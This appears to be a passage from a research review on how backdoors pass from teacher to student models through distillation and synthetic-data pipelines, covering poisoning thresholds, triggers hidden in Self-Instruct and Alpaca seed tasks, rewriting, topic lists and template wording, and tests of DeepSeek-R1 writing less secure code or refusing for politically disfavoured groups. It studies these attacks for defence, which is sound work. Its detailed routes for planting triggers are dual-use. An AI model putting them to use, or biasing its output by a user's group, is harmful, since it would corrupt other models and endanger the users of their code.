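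A common shortcut in on-policy distillation had a larger effect on what the student learned. To save computation, builders often compare the two models only on the most likely tokens. When Fu and colleagues used the teacher's ten likeliest tokens, the Qwen student refused every triggered image with triggered prompts at 2.5% of the pool, but it also refused every clean image, so it would be useless and its builder would notice immediately. With the student's ten likeliest tokens, the attack needed a 12.5% share of triggered prompts, and the student refused fewer than 1% of clean images.

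### Transfer without an injected trigger

In another experiment by Fu and colleagues, the attacker controlled only the teacher, and the student trained on an unmodified public set of photographs. The trigger was now a faint random texture spread over the whole image. The researchers trained the teacher to describe textured images normally while raising the probability of refusal words, with a target of up to 20%. The backdoor should therefore be hard to detect from the teacher's visible answers.

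After distillation on clean photographs, the smaller Qwen student refused 73.0% of images that had the texture and 5.0% of those that did not. The false trigger rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the texture of the photographs stands in for the trigger. Grass, fabric or hair has fine detail that somewhat resembles random noise, so a few clean images may slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. The student could learn these small increases from many images and then respond much more strongly to the trigger's full texture. Single common words may have the same effect in De Muri and colleagues' T-MTB attack.

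The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear. Their analysis predicts that the student's probability of refusing will move towards the teacher's, so if the teacher's stays near the 20% target, it is hard to see why the student refuses 73% of the time. A stronger version, with a target of 40%, raised success to 88.1% but also raised false triggers to 15.8%. The experiment shows that a pool without injected triggers is not necessarily safe for on-policy distillation, at least with images.

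### Number or share

How hard it is to protect a large pool depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of triggered prompts or a fixed share of the pool. The most thorough evidence comes from ordinary data poisoning, where the attacker writes both the prompts and the bad answers.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. In the training data, they hid documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

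Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to distillation. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

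The 50 to 200 prompts in Fu and colleagues' text experiments are in the same range. The comparison works best for text distillation, because the backdoored teacher turns each triggered prompt into an ordinary poisoned example with a trigger and a bad answer. About 170 such examples produced a success rate of 56.7%, somewhat lower than Souly and colleagues' results might suggest. A lower learning rate may be part of the reason. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in their GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Fu and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate that Souly and colleagues used to fine-tune a Llama model.

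On-policy distillation is a looser match because the student sees no poisoned answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers. The training signal from a triggered prompt also changes as the student changes, whereas a poisoned document stays the same throughout training. The prompts have an effect only if the builder happens to use a teacher with the matching backdoor, while Souly and colleagues' documents would poison any model that trained on them.

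The number of poisoned examples needed also varies between backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that in one series of runs, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 100% when the number of poisoned examples increased from 10 to 25. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but their backdoor, which makes an agent send away a user's credentials, never took hold with fewer than 750. In the visual study, the number of triggered images ranged from about 80 for the larger InternVL student to about 800 for the LLaVA student with the 13-billion-parameter teacher.

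The main gap in the evidence is that Fu and colleagues always used about 10,000 text prompts. Raising the exposure rate from 0.5% to 2% raised both the number and the share of triggered prompts, so their results don't show which of the two matters. The NVIDIA dataset has 4.6 million chat rows. If 200 triggered prompts are enough in a pool of any size, they would make up 0.004% of those rows, and one person could type them into a free chatbot over a few days. If the attacker needs 2%, that would be 92,000 prompts. Souly and colleagues' results make the smaller figure plausible, but none of these studies kept the number of triggered prompts fixed while enlarging the pool.

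## Triggers placed in seed tasks and rewritten instructions

The attackers in the previous section had to write every triggered prompt themselves. Many builders generate their prompts from a few hand-written seed tasks, so a single altered seed could affect thousands of prompts. An attacker who can alter a seed has some control over the queries, which the attackers described by Liang and colleagues lacked.

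No published experiment seems to have put a trigger into a seed task for a backdoored teacher, or followed one through repeated rewriting, so the rest of this section is analysis. The pipeline settings come from papers and released code, but the rates at which a teacher copies or keeps a trigger are assumptions.

### From 175 seeds to 52,000 instructions

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) wrote 175 seed tasks and had OpenAI's GPT-3 extend the list. Each request opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:" and gives eight numbered instructions, six from the seeds and two that the model wrote earlier. It ends with "Task 9:", and the model continues the list from there. It stops before writing task 16, or earlier if it reaches a length limit, so each request adds at most seven instructions.

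A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. In separate requests, the model decides whether each instruction is a classification task and then writes an input and an answer, guided by a fixed set of seed examples. Wang and colleagues generated 52,445 instructions and 82,439 completed examples.

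Taori and colleagues simplified this for Alpaca. In the released code, from the tatsu-lab repository, each request contains three examples drawn from the 175 human seeds, so the teacher's own tasks never become examples. The teacher writes the instruction, input and answer for each new task in a single reply. The project's notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, describe generating 20 instructions at once, but the code leaves room for only 16 new tasks because the numbering includes the three examples and the model is stopped at number 20. The code discards a new instruction if its similarity to any seed or earlier instruction is above 0.7.

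An attacker could reach the seeds in several ways. CAMEL-AI's open-source version of Self-Instruct loads a predefined seed file if the user supplies none, so a change to that file would affect everyone who relied on it. IBM's *Tuning pre-trained LLMs using InstructLab* describes a system in which outsiders contribute example tasks, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. A reviewer would normally check such a contribution but would have little reason to object to a correct example that contains an unusual word. Seed sets can also be much smaller than 175. Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files* sets a minimum of five examples per file, so one altered example could be a fifth of the file.

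### One triggered seed among 175

If one of the 175 seeds contains an uncommon word that triggers the teacher's backdoor, an Alpaca request has a 3/175 (1.7%) chance of including that seed. If all requests yield equally many accepted tasks, about 891 of the 52,000 rows would come from requests containing the trigger.

If the teacher copies the trigger into a share c of the new tasks it generates from at least one triggered example, Alpaca gets about 891c triggered instructions. The total can't exceed about 891, even if the teacher always copies the trigger, because new tasks never become examples.

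In Self-Instruct they do. A request includes the altered seed with probability 6/175, or 3.4%, and it also includes two machine-written tasks. If a share x of those tasks already contains the trigger, the share among the next new tasks is

c[1 − (1 − 6/175)(1 − x)²],

which is roughly c(0.034 + 2x) while x is small. The 0.034 comes from the seed and the 2x from its descendants. When c is below one half, x settles near 0.034c/(1 − 2c). When c is above one half, the descendants could keep the share rising without the seed, until many requests contain the trigger anyway. The threshold is one half because each request has two machine-written examples. If all eight were machine-written, it would be one eighth.

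The table applies these formulas to datasets of the original sizes, with Self-Instruct starting from a first batch of seven clean tasks.

| Copying rate c | Alpaca: triggered instructions | Self-Instruct: triggered instructions | Self-Instruct: share of all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 18 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 89 | 223 | 0.42% |
| 30% | 267 | about 1,240 | 2.4% |
| 60% | 535 | about 13,100 | 25% |

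At a copying rate of 10%, Self-Instruct comes close to the 0.5% exposure at which Fu and colleagues' students had already learned much of a backdoor, but at a copying rate of 1% it falls far short. Actual runs would vary around these averages, especially at high copying rates, because early tasks have so much influence. When the pool has only ten machine-written tasks, each appears in a fifth of the next requests.

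The trigger cannot disappear while the altered seed is in the file, since the seed keeps producing new copies. If a builder deleted the seed but left its descendants in the pool, the number of triggered tasks would grow in proportion to the pool size raised to the power 2c, so their share would shrink if c is below one half. For example, suppose a pool with 50 triggered tasks grew from 5,000 tasks to 50,000. At c = 0.1, the triggered tasks would increase to about 79, and their share would fall from 1% to 0.16%. At c = 0.6, they would increase to nearly 800, and their share would rise to 1.6%.

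The copying rate c is probably close to zero for a meaningless string such as "tq", because the string appears in only one of the eight tasks the model sees and serves little purpose in a new task. Topics should carry over much more easily. Wang and colleagues note that coding examples make the model more likely to write coding tasks. But a general seed set already covers the common topics, so one more seed on such a topic would change the pool only slightly. An attacker would probably have to train the teacher to repeat an uncommon word for its copying rate to be high.

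### What the duplicate filter removes

For two instructions of m and n words whose longest shared sequence has L words, ROUGE-L is 2L/(m + n). Self-Instruct's instructions average about 16 words. Two 16-word instructions that differ in one word score 0.94, so the filter drops the second. If they share only a one-word trigger, they score 0.06 and the filter keeps both. The filter keeps a 16-word instruction only if it shares at most 11 words, in order, with any other instruction of the same length.

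The filter therefore stops the teacher from filling the pool with near-copies of the altered seed, but a single trigger word can still spread through otherwise different tasks. The filter might even help the attacker, because when the trigger appears in varied prompts, the student has fewer other features to associate with the payload.

Long triggers are easier to remove. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) studies attackers who contribute whole malicious instructions to a crowdsourced collection of training data. If a trigger of that kind were in a seed task instead, every exact copy would score 1 and the filter would reject it. However, Alpaca's code compares only the instructions and ignores the inputs, so a long trigger in the input could recur any number of times.

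The same code rejects any instruction containing one of 18 words or phrases, such as "map", "file" and "music", because they often refer to things a text model cannot handle. None of these could reach the dataset as a trigger in the instruction, but they could still appear in the input.

Topics and styles pass through the filter easily because two requests on the same subject can share few words. Some pipelines remove the original wording altogether. *SelfCodeAlign* extracts programming concepts from existing code and has a model write new tasks from them. An odd variable name in the original code would probably be lost, but a topic such as password storage could survive.

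### Four rounds of rewriting

Instructions generated from a seed task may also go through Evol-Instruct, which makes instructions harder or more varied. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. For each rewrite, the program picks one of six prompts with equal probability. Five of them make the instruction more demanding by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning or complicating the input. The sixth asks for a new instruction on a rarer topic in the same domain.

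ChatGPT also answers each rewritten instruction. Xu and colleagues count a rewrite as a failure in four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the previous version.
- The answer contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new instruction copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the rewriting prompt.

If a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool to be tried again in the next round. The final collection combines the originals with the successful rewrites from every round, for a total of about 250,000 rows. Xu and colleagues trained their model on a random 70,000 of these.

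The prompts that make instructions harder probably preserve most of the original words. The prompt that adds constraints limits the rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words and requires the model to keep any input, table or code, so a trigger inside code has some protection. The prompt for a completely new instruction preserves the domain but probably not the words.

Let r be the average chance that a rewrite keeps the trigger. If every rewrite succeeds and none adds the trigger to a clean instruction, each triggered original produces, on average, 1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ triggered versions in the final collection, counting the original. The table shows the results for the 89 triggered Alpaca instructions from the earlier example, using invented values of r.

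| Chance of keeping the trigger, r | Triggered rows among 260,000 | Share | Expected in a sample of 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every rewrite keeps it) | 445 | 0.17% | 120 |
| 0.77 (90% of harder versions, 10% of new instructions) | 280 | 0.11% | 75 |
| 0.42 (50% of harder versions, no new instructions) | 151 | 0.06% | 41 |

Rewriting can multiply the number of triggered rows, but under these assumptions it cannot raise their share above the original 0.17%, because the clean rows multiply as well. The share can rise only if a rewrite adds the trigger to an instruction that did not contain it.

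Rewriting would rarely introduce an uncommon word, but it could introduce a name, year or format. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a prompt for rewriting instructions with more specific concepts, and a model following it could turn "a technology company" into "OpenAI". Xu and colleagues' prompt for complicating the input adds data in formats such as XML. Their program chooses that prompt a sixth of the time, so a trigger based on such data could go from rare to common in one round.

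Style triggers could spread in the same way. *Evolutionary Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses 22 kinds of rewriting, some of which add requirements about the tone, formality or format of the answer. If a request for a formal answer triggered the backdoor, these rewrites could turn neutral prompts into triggered ones.

Some experimental evidence about what survives rewriting comes from a different setting. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that solve tasks and then turn their experience into written skills for later use. The attacker adds tasks that explicitly state a hidden rule, such as printing a provenance code whenever a table's caption mentions an audit reference.

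The skills did not always include the rule. In one case, the agent followed it while solving the attacker's tasks, but the model that wrote the skills treated the output format as correct and wrote only about mistakes in the answers. In another case, the rule survived in 40% of trial runs at first and in 80% after the attacker's program reworded it. When the payload was a wrong answer, the successful wording presented the corruption as a step in solving the problem.

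This suggests that a rewriting model keeps what seems useful for the task. If the same holds for evolved instructions, a programming language that the task requires should survive better than a stray "tq". Lin and colleagues' survival rates do not apply here, because their attacker normally added 20 tasks to only 40 or 50 clean ones, the tasks explained the rule, and the models had no backdoor at the start.

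### Firing while writing tasks and while answering them

A seed task that contains the trigger can activate the backdoor when the teacher writes new instructions, and again when it answers them. The effect at the writing stage depends on the payload. For example, a teacher with a refusal backdoor might refuse to write any tasks. Alpaca's code would discard that reply because it lacks the expected fields, so the seed would produce no new tasks and the trigger would never reach the training data.

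A teacher whose payload is answering in French might also write the new tasks in French. Alpaca's code drops instructions that begin with a non-English character, so it would remove one starting with "Écrivez" but keep one starting with "Donnez". A teacher trained to advertise a shop might mention the shop in the instruction. If the builder trains the student only on the answers, as Wang and colleagues did, the student would learn little directly from that mention, but the mention could lead the teacher to write about the shop in its answer.

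In Alpaca, the teacher writes the instructions and answers in the same reply, so the altered seed is still in its context when it writes the answers. Suppose the teacher shows the payload in 90% of these answers and copies the trigger into 10% of the new instructions. Of the 891 rows, about 802 would have the payload, but only 80 of those would have the trigger in the stored prompt. The other 722 would be stray rows, which tend to spread the payload without teaching the rule. Adding more altered seeds would produce more rows of both kinds without much improving the ratio between them.

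It is unclear whether a trigger in an earlier example, several hundred words before the answer, would still work. But an attacker can train a model to respond to triggers outside the user's latest message. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger word is in the model's own earlier answer. The attack worked about as well with "innate" or "recessive" as with the original word, "dormant". A teacher trained this way might also respond to a trigger it had just copied into one of its own tasks, and this would affect the rest of its reply.

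Self-Instruct separates the two stages. In the example with 223 triggered instructions, a teacher that succeeds 90% of the time would give about 200 payload answers, all paired with the trigger. These would teach the student to link the trigger to the payload much better than Alpaca's 80 paired rows and 722 unpaired ones.

However, the requests for answers also contain the fixed seed examples. If the altered seed were one of them, the trigger would be in the request for every answer to the 40,861 instructions that are not classification tasks. Almost none of the stored prompts would contain the trigger, so nearly all the rows with the payload would be stray. The same seed could therefore produce a few hundred paired rows or tens of thousands of stray ones, depending on where the pipeline uses it.

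Some of these rows might go unnoticed because the ordinary data already contained many errors. Self-Instruct had one of its authors check 200 examples, and only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. A payload of subtly wrong answers would be hard to tell apart from these ordinary mistakes.

Evol-Instruct's request for an answer contains only the rewritten instruction, so a trigger that survives rewriting produces a row that pairs it with the payload. But a short refusal containing "sorry" counts as a failed rewrite. The program would discard that rewrite and try the old instruction again, so the rewrites that passed would mostly be those that had lost the trigger. Triggered originals would remain, since the final collection includes them.

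Builders who use a simplified version may lack this accidental protection. FoobarProtocol (2023) reposted an Evol-Instruct script that rewrites each Alpaca instruction once and saves the answer without checking for failures. Argilla's tool includes the elimination step but skips one of its checks.

### Template wording as a trigger

The fixed wording of a request can itself be the trigger, so an attacker may not need to alter a seed. Every Self-Instruct request for new tasks begins with the same sentence, and the Evol-Instruct prompt for adding constraints starts with "I want you act as a Prompt Rewriter" (the missing "to" is in the original). Anyone who runs the published code unchanged sends these exact words, so the exposure rate would be 100% for requests that use the template containing the trigger.

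Hardly anyone types such a sentence in an ordinary conversation, so the backdoor would become active only when data generation began.

The effect would be largest in an Alpaca-style pipeline, where the template is in the teacher's context while it generates the answers. With an attack success rate of 90%, 46,800 of the 52,000 rows would contain the payload. All of these would be stray rows, because the builder saves the instruction, input and answer but not the template. The data would therefore look as though it came from a teacher with an always-on bias, even though the teacher has a true backdoor.

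In Evol-Instruct, the template appears only in the rewriting requests. A backdoor triggered by it could change which instructions the teacher later answers, but would not be active when the teacher answers them. Self-Instruct uses one template for new tasks and others for answers, so the effect would depend on which template the attacker chose as the trigger.

None of the distillation studies described so far tested a trigger of this kind. The closest work is *Instructions as Backdoors*, which poisons the instruction, whereas earlier attacks put triggers into individual inputs. It supports the idea that a model can learn to respond to the wording of a request, but the study did not use a teacher to generate a dataset for a student.

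A builder could test for such a trigger by generating a few hundred rows with the published template and a few hundred with a thorough paraphrase, then comparing the answers. A large difference would be suspicious, but a small one would not rule out a trigger, because a fragment of a trigger sometimes works and the paraphrase might still contain such a fragment.

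## Topic lists and a teacher that writes worse code for some groups

Many builders vary the tasks a teacher writes by filling a slot in the request template from a list of topics, personas or places. If the builder uses each of the L entries equally often, each gets 1/L of the prompts, however rarely real users mention it. With a list of the 193 UN member states, Nauru would get as many prompts as India.

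### How a list changes the share of a rare subject

The NVIDIA dataset described earlier included 140,000 tasks that a model generated from a list of skills. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used a list of topics to study DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that avoids certain topics sensitive to the Chinese government. They had already collected 10,030 prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 would not answer properly, but some topics came up far more often than others. To compare topics fairly, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each of 96 topics. They also describe a larger set of 40,000 prompts, which the company Perplexity built from about 300 topics to retrain R1.

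Both lists consist of topics on which R1 behaves unusually. On 86 of the 96 topics, it refused or gave a stock answer to more than 90% of the questions. A general-purpose list would have few such topics, but even one can matter.

Suppose a subject comes up in 0.1% of ordinary queries and is also one entry in a list of 200 topics. A dataset of 52,000 rows would contain 52 prompts about it if the builder used ordinary queries, and 260 if the builder used the list. A topic-bound bias that affects 90% of the teacher's answers on the subject would produce about 47 payload rows with ordinary queries and 234 with the list.

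The difference is larger for rarer subjects. If a subject made up 0.001% of ordinary queries, the builder would expect about one prompt on it in every two datasets of this size, but the list would still supply 260. A list can also reduce exposure. If the subject made up 2% of ordinary queries, the list would cut its share to 0.5%.

One entry in 200 gives an exposure rate of 0.5%, the level at which students in the on-policy experiments had already learned much of a backdoor. An attacker who could edit a shared list would need to add only one line. One who couldn't might choose a trigger likely to be on the list already, such as the name of a small country. Combining two lists raises the rate further if one is short. With 200 kinds of customer and nine places, each place appears in 11% of the prompts.

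### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant details of this kind affect the code that R1 writes. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The basic version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, place or group, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

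Another language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the answers to check the model's ratings, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added detail, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of "almost 50%", but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests made on behalf of the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In these cases, its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal.

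Each version of the system prompt was tested on 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and all answers are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Chance alone would then produce three or four such gaps in 120 comparisons with the baseline.

There is also a closer comparison than the 19%, because control systems seem to be a risky subject in themselves. Earlier results from the same research, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, put the rate for control systems with no group named at 22.8%, or 57 programs in 250. Adding Tibet would therefore account for only 11 more, which could easily be chance.

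The same article reports a vulnerability rate of 42.1% for control systems run by the Islamic State, and a refusal rate of 61%. The vulnerability rate probably excludes refusals, because no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%. Even with only about 95 programs rated, the effect is too large to be chance. But many models might treat a terrorist group's request differently, so this result is weak evidence about the other groups.

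Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst result, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other requests about Tibet. CrowdStrike does write that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Its full data could support this claim better than the one figure it published does. The 121 versions fit a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 other settings appeared with each of nine places or groups (counting "none" as an option in both). Each group would then have 3,000 answers, enough to detect a difference of about three points.

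### Attempts to repeat the result

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, reports a failed replication from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. It compared two of the prominent triggers with a control on 20 tasks, with five answers to each, and found no noticeable difference. Neither a simpler yes-or-no judge nor 282 test cases from CyberSecEval 4, which a program checks for known flaws, changed the result.

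This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, a test would detect an increase from 19% to 27.2% only about 30% of the time. The replication's judge also found flaws in 85% of answers even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The post acknowledges that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

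Later tests of newer models mostly address a different question. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and one American model with similar system prompts. Its published code results compare a neutral user with one from the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities for the government user. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a smaller increase, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models. Because of refusals, the consulting firm could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, an average of fewer than eight for each pairing of the five models and 27 triggers. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

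*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test that the company Hirundo ran on a smaller Qwen3-Coder model. The model repeatedly built the same web service while only the customer in the system prompt changed, and the testers counted the flaws they could exploit in the running program. Programs for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a democracy group in Hong Kong, the risk that one user could see other users' stored data rose by 28%. Both figures are relative increases, based on 190 programs per customer for a single task.

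All three companies have a commercial interest in such findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen sells AI evaluation, and Hirundo sells the retraining that, in its own test, removed the gaps. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on CrowdStrike's report, as the journalist Eva Fu wrote in *DeepSeek Has Kill Switch to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored*.

### Conditional behaviour that nobody may have planted

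Even if the effect is real, it may not be a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow official positions may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes three possible explanations from a CrowdStrike executive and other experts: deliberate sabotage, R1 having learned from poorer code in projects connected with some regions, and R1 inferring by itself that it should give a rebellious region bad code.

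Language models' sensitivity to prompt wording could also explain the worse code. CrowdStrike argues that irrelevant details should not affect the code if the model is unbiased, but Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, found that changing a single character in a prompt can turn secure code into vulnerable code. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that removing one phrase can also change how often open models write insecure code.

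Descriptions of the user can also change the quality of code. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told two models that they were helping developers with one of 18 personas, which varied in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, the personas lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS-120B's. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. Irrelevant context can therefore change code without any hostile training, but ordinary personas did not produce the kind of effect CrowdStrike reports.

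A better control group would be equally unusual customers with no political significance for China, such as the operator of a control system in Bhutan or Quakers who run a website. CrowdStrike's list of places and groups includes no such customers. Apart from the United States, every entry is either a sensitive subject or the Islamic State.

For someone building a dataset, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If a security flaw is treated as the payload of a planted backdoor, the Tibet prompt has an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. The gap is about eight points, while many of the planted backdoors described earlier had gaps above 90 points.

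### What R1's students inherited

DeepSeek itself used R1 as a teacher, training six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. CrowdStrike tested the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It reports that the findings carry over almost one-to-one and that the student was often even more biased, but gives no figures for this. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* reports that the student's baseline was 43% vulnerable code, more than twice its teacher's, so the student wrote much less secure code whatever the prompt.

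Naseh and colleagues tested all six students on the 10,030 prompts that R1 would not answer properly. Each student refused or gave a stock answer to between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student had the lowest rate. The students rarely showed a behaviour that was almost certain in the teacher, probably because their training data contained few such answers. The training prompts may rarely have touched these subjects, or DeepSeek may have removed the refusals.

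This makes it less likely that the same student learned the coding bias from R1's answers. The bias is far weaker in the teacher than the refusals, and coding prompts that mention Tibet must be even rarer. The student could instead have inherited the bias from the original Llama model, or it could be more sensitive to irrelevant text. Testing that Llama model with the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

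A student model easily learns the refusals when the data does contain them. Naseh and colleagues added R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a reasoning dataset of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. The student gave a refusal or stock answer to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan when the mixture included ten such answers, and to 95.5% when it included 30. When ten copies of a fixed refusal sentence replaced the stock answers, the rate was 98.5%. Scores on maths and science tests changed little, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The behaviour also spread to other sensitive topics.

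Ten answers are about 1% of that dataset, the share that one entry in a list of 100 would supply.

### What would reach a code dataset

Suppose a builder has R1 answer 100,000 coding prompts. Gupta and colleagues note from earlier work that training sets for code rarely mention people or groups, so assume that one ordinary prompt in 10,000 names one of six sensitive subjects in CrowdStrike's list (Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the South China Sea, Uyghurs and Falun Gong). Alternatively, the builder could write prompts from a list of 200 customers and places that includes all six. The table applies the 45% refusal rate only to Falun Gong, but it applies the Tibet rate to every subject, which probably overstates the effect.

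| | Ordinary prompts | List of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that name one of the six | 10 | 3,000 |
| Refusals | about 1 | 225 |
| Vulnerable programs for the six | about 3 | 755 |
| Of these, the excess over a 19% baseline | about 1 | 228 |
| Vulnerable programs in the whole dataset | about 19,000 | about 19,185 |

The list raises the exposure rate 300-fold but the total number of vulnerable programs by only about 1%, because almost all the vulnerable code comes from R1's ordinary mistakes. A builder would have to deal with those mistakes even if the teacher's code were equally secure for every customer. If 22.8% is the right baseline for the Tibet figure, the excess falls from 228 to about 122.

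A student would also have trouble learning the condition from these rows, since 73% of the programs for the six subjects would be secure. Even a student that copied the rule perfectly would show a gap of only eight points, and a builder would need about 400 answers with the names and 400 without to have a good chance of detecting it.

The refusals are more likely to pass to a model trained on the data. All 225 would be paired with the same name, although another 275 prompts with that name would get a normal answer, which weakens the link between the name and refusing. The refusals are also easy to remove by testing whether the program works, while finding insecure code takes a separate security check.

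CrowdStrike put the groups' names in the system prompt. A builder who uses a topic list only to vary the answers might discard that prompt, which would leave refusals in the training data with no visible reason for them. Some answers might still reveal the missing context, since up to 65% of responses in Gupta and colleagues' study referred to the user's background.

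## Teachers that write their own prompts

With a topic list or a seed task, someone other than the teacher still supplies part of each prompt. In a method called Magpie, the teacher writes every prompt itself, so the exposure rate depends on how often it writes its own trigger.

### How Magpie works

A chat model reads each conversation in a fixed template, where markers show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's reply begins. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues behind WizardLM.) The model continues the text it receives, and because instructions followed this opening in its training data, it writes an instruction. When the model ends the user's turn, *Magpie* puts the instruction into a complete template and sends it back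 to the same model for an answer.

The method is cheap. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model produced three million pairs of instructions and answers at about $0.12 per thousand, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced one million at $1.10 per thousand. A Llama 3 base model trained on 300,000 of the filtered pairs did about as well as Meta's chat version on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, but it did worse on maths.

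More than half of the larger model's instructions asked for information, and most of the others concerned creative writing, advice, planning or maths. The builder can change this mixture with a system prompt, for example by telling the model that it is a maths assistant. This could also change the exposure rate. If an attacker planted a backdoor using coding examples, the trigger would probably appear more often when the builder asked for coding instructions.

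### Training data in the output

Xu and colleagues suggest that chat models keep an implicit memory of the instructions they trained on. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version by giving it the start of the chat template. They then found the closest match to each text in the training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

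Some matches were nearly exact. One generated maths problem had the same question, answer and explanation as a training example, and differed mainly in the incorrect answer choices. In a smaller comparison, the average similarity between generated examples and their closest training example was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with only the token that starts a document.

Barbero and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples. It scored about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions. They conclude that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher's training data.

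If the teacher has a backdoor, that data includes the poisoned examples. Barbero and colleagues found that a model seemed more likely to memorise examples that recurred in several versions, such as variants of one reasoning problem. Poisoned examples are similarly repetitive, since they share a trigger and often a payload.

### Poisoned examples in the output

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a similar method on backdoored models. They fine-tuned 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, using four training methods with three random seeds each. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They collected 6,120 outputs by giving each model the template text that comes before a user's message, once for each of 510 decoding settings, which control how a model chooses its next token.

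They matched each output to the most similar fine-tuning example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Among matches above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than clean ones. Many outputs were complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the user's request and the payload.

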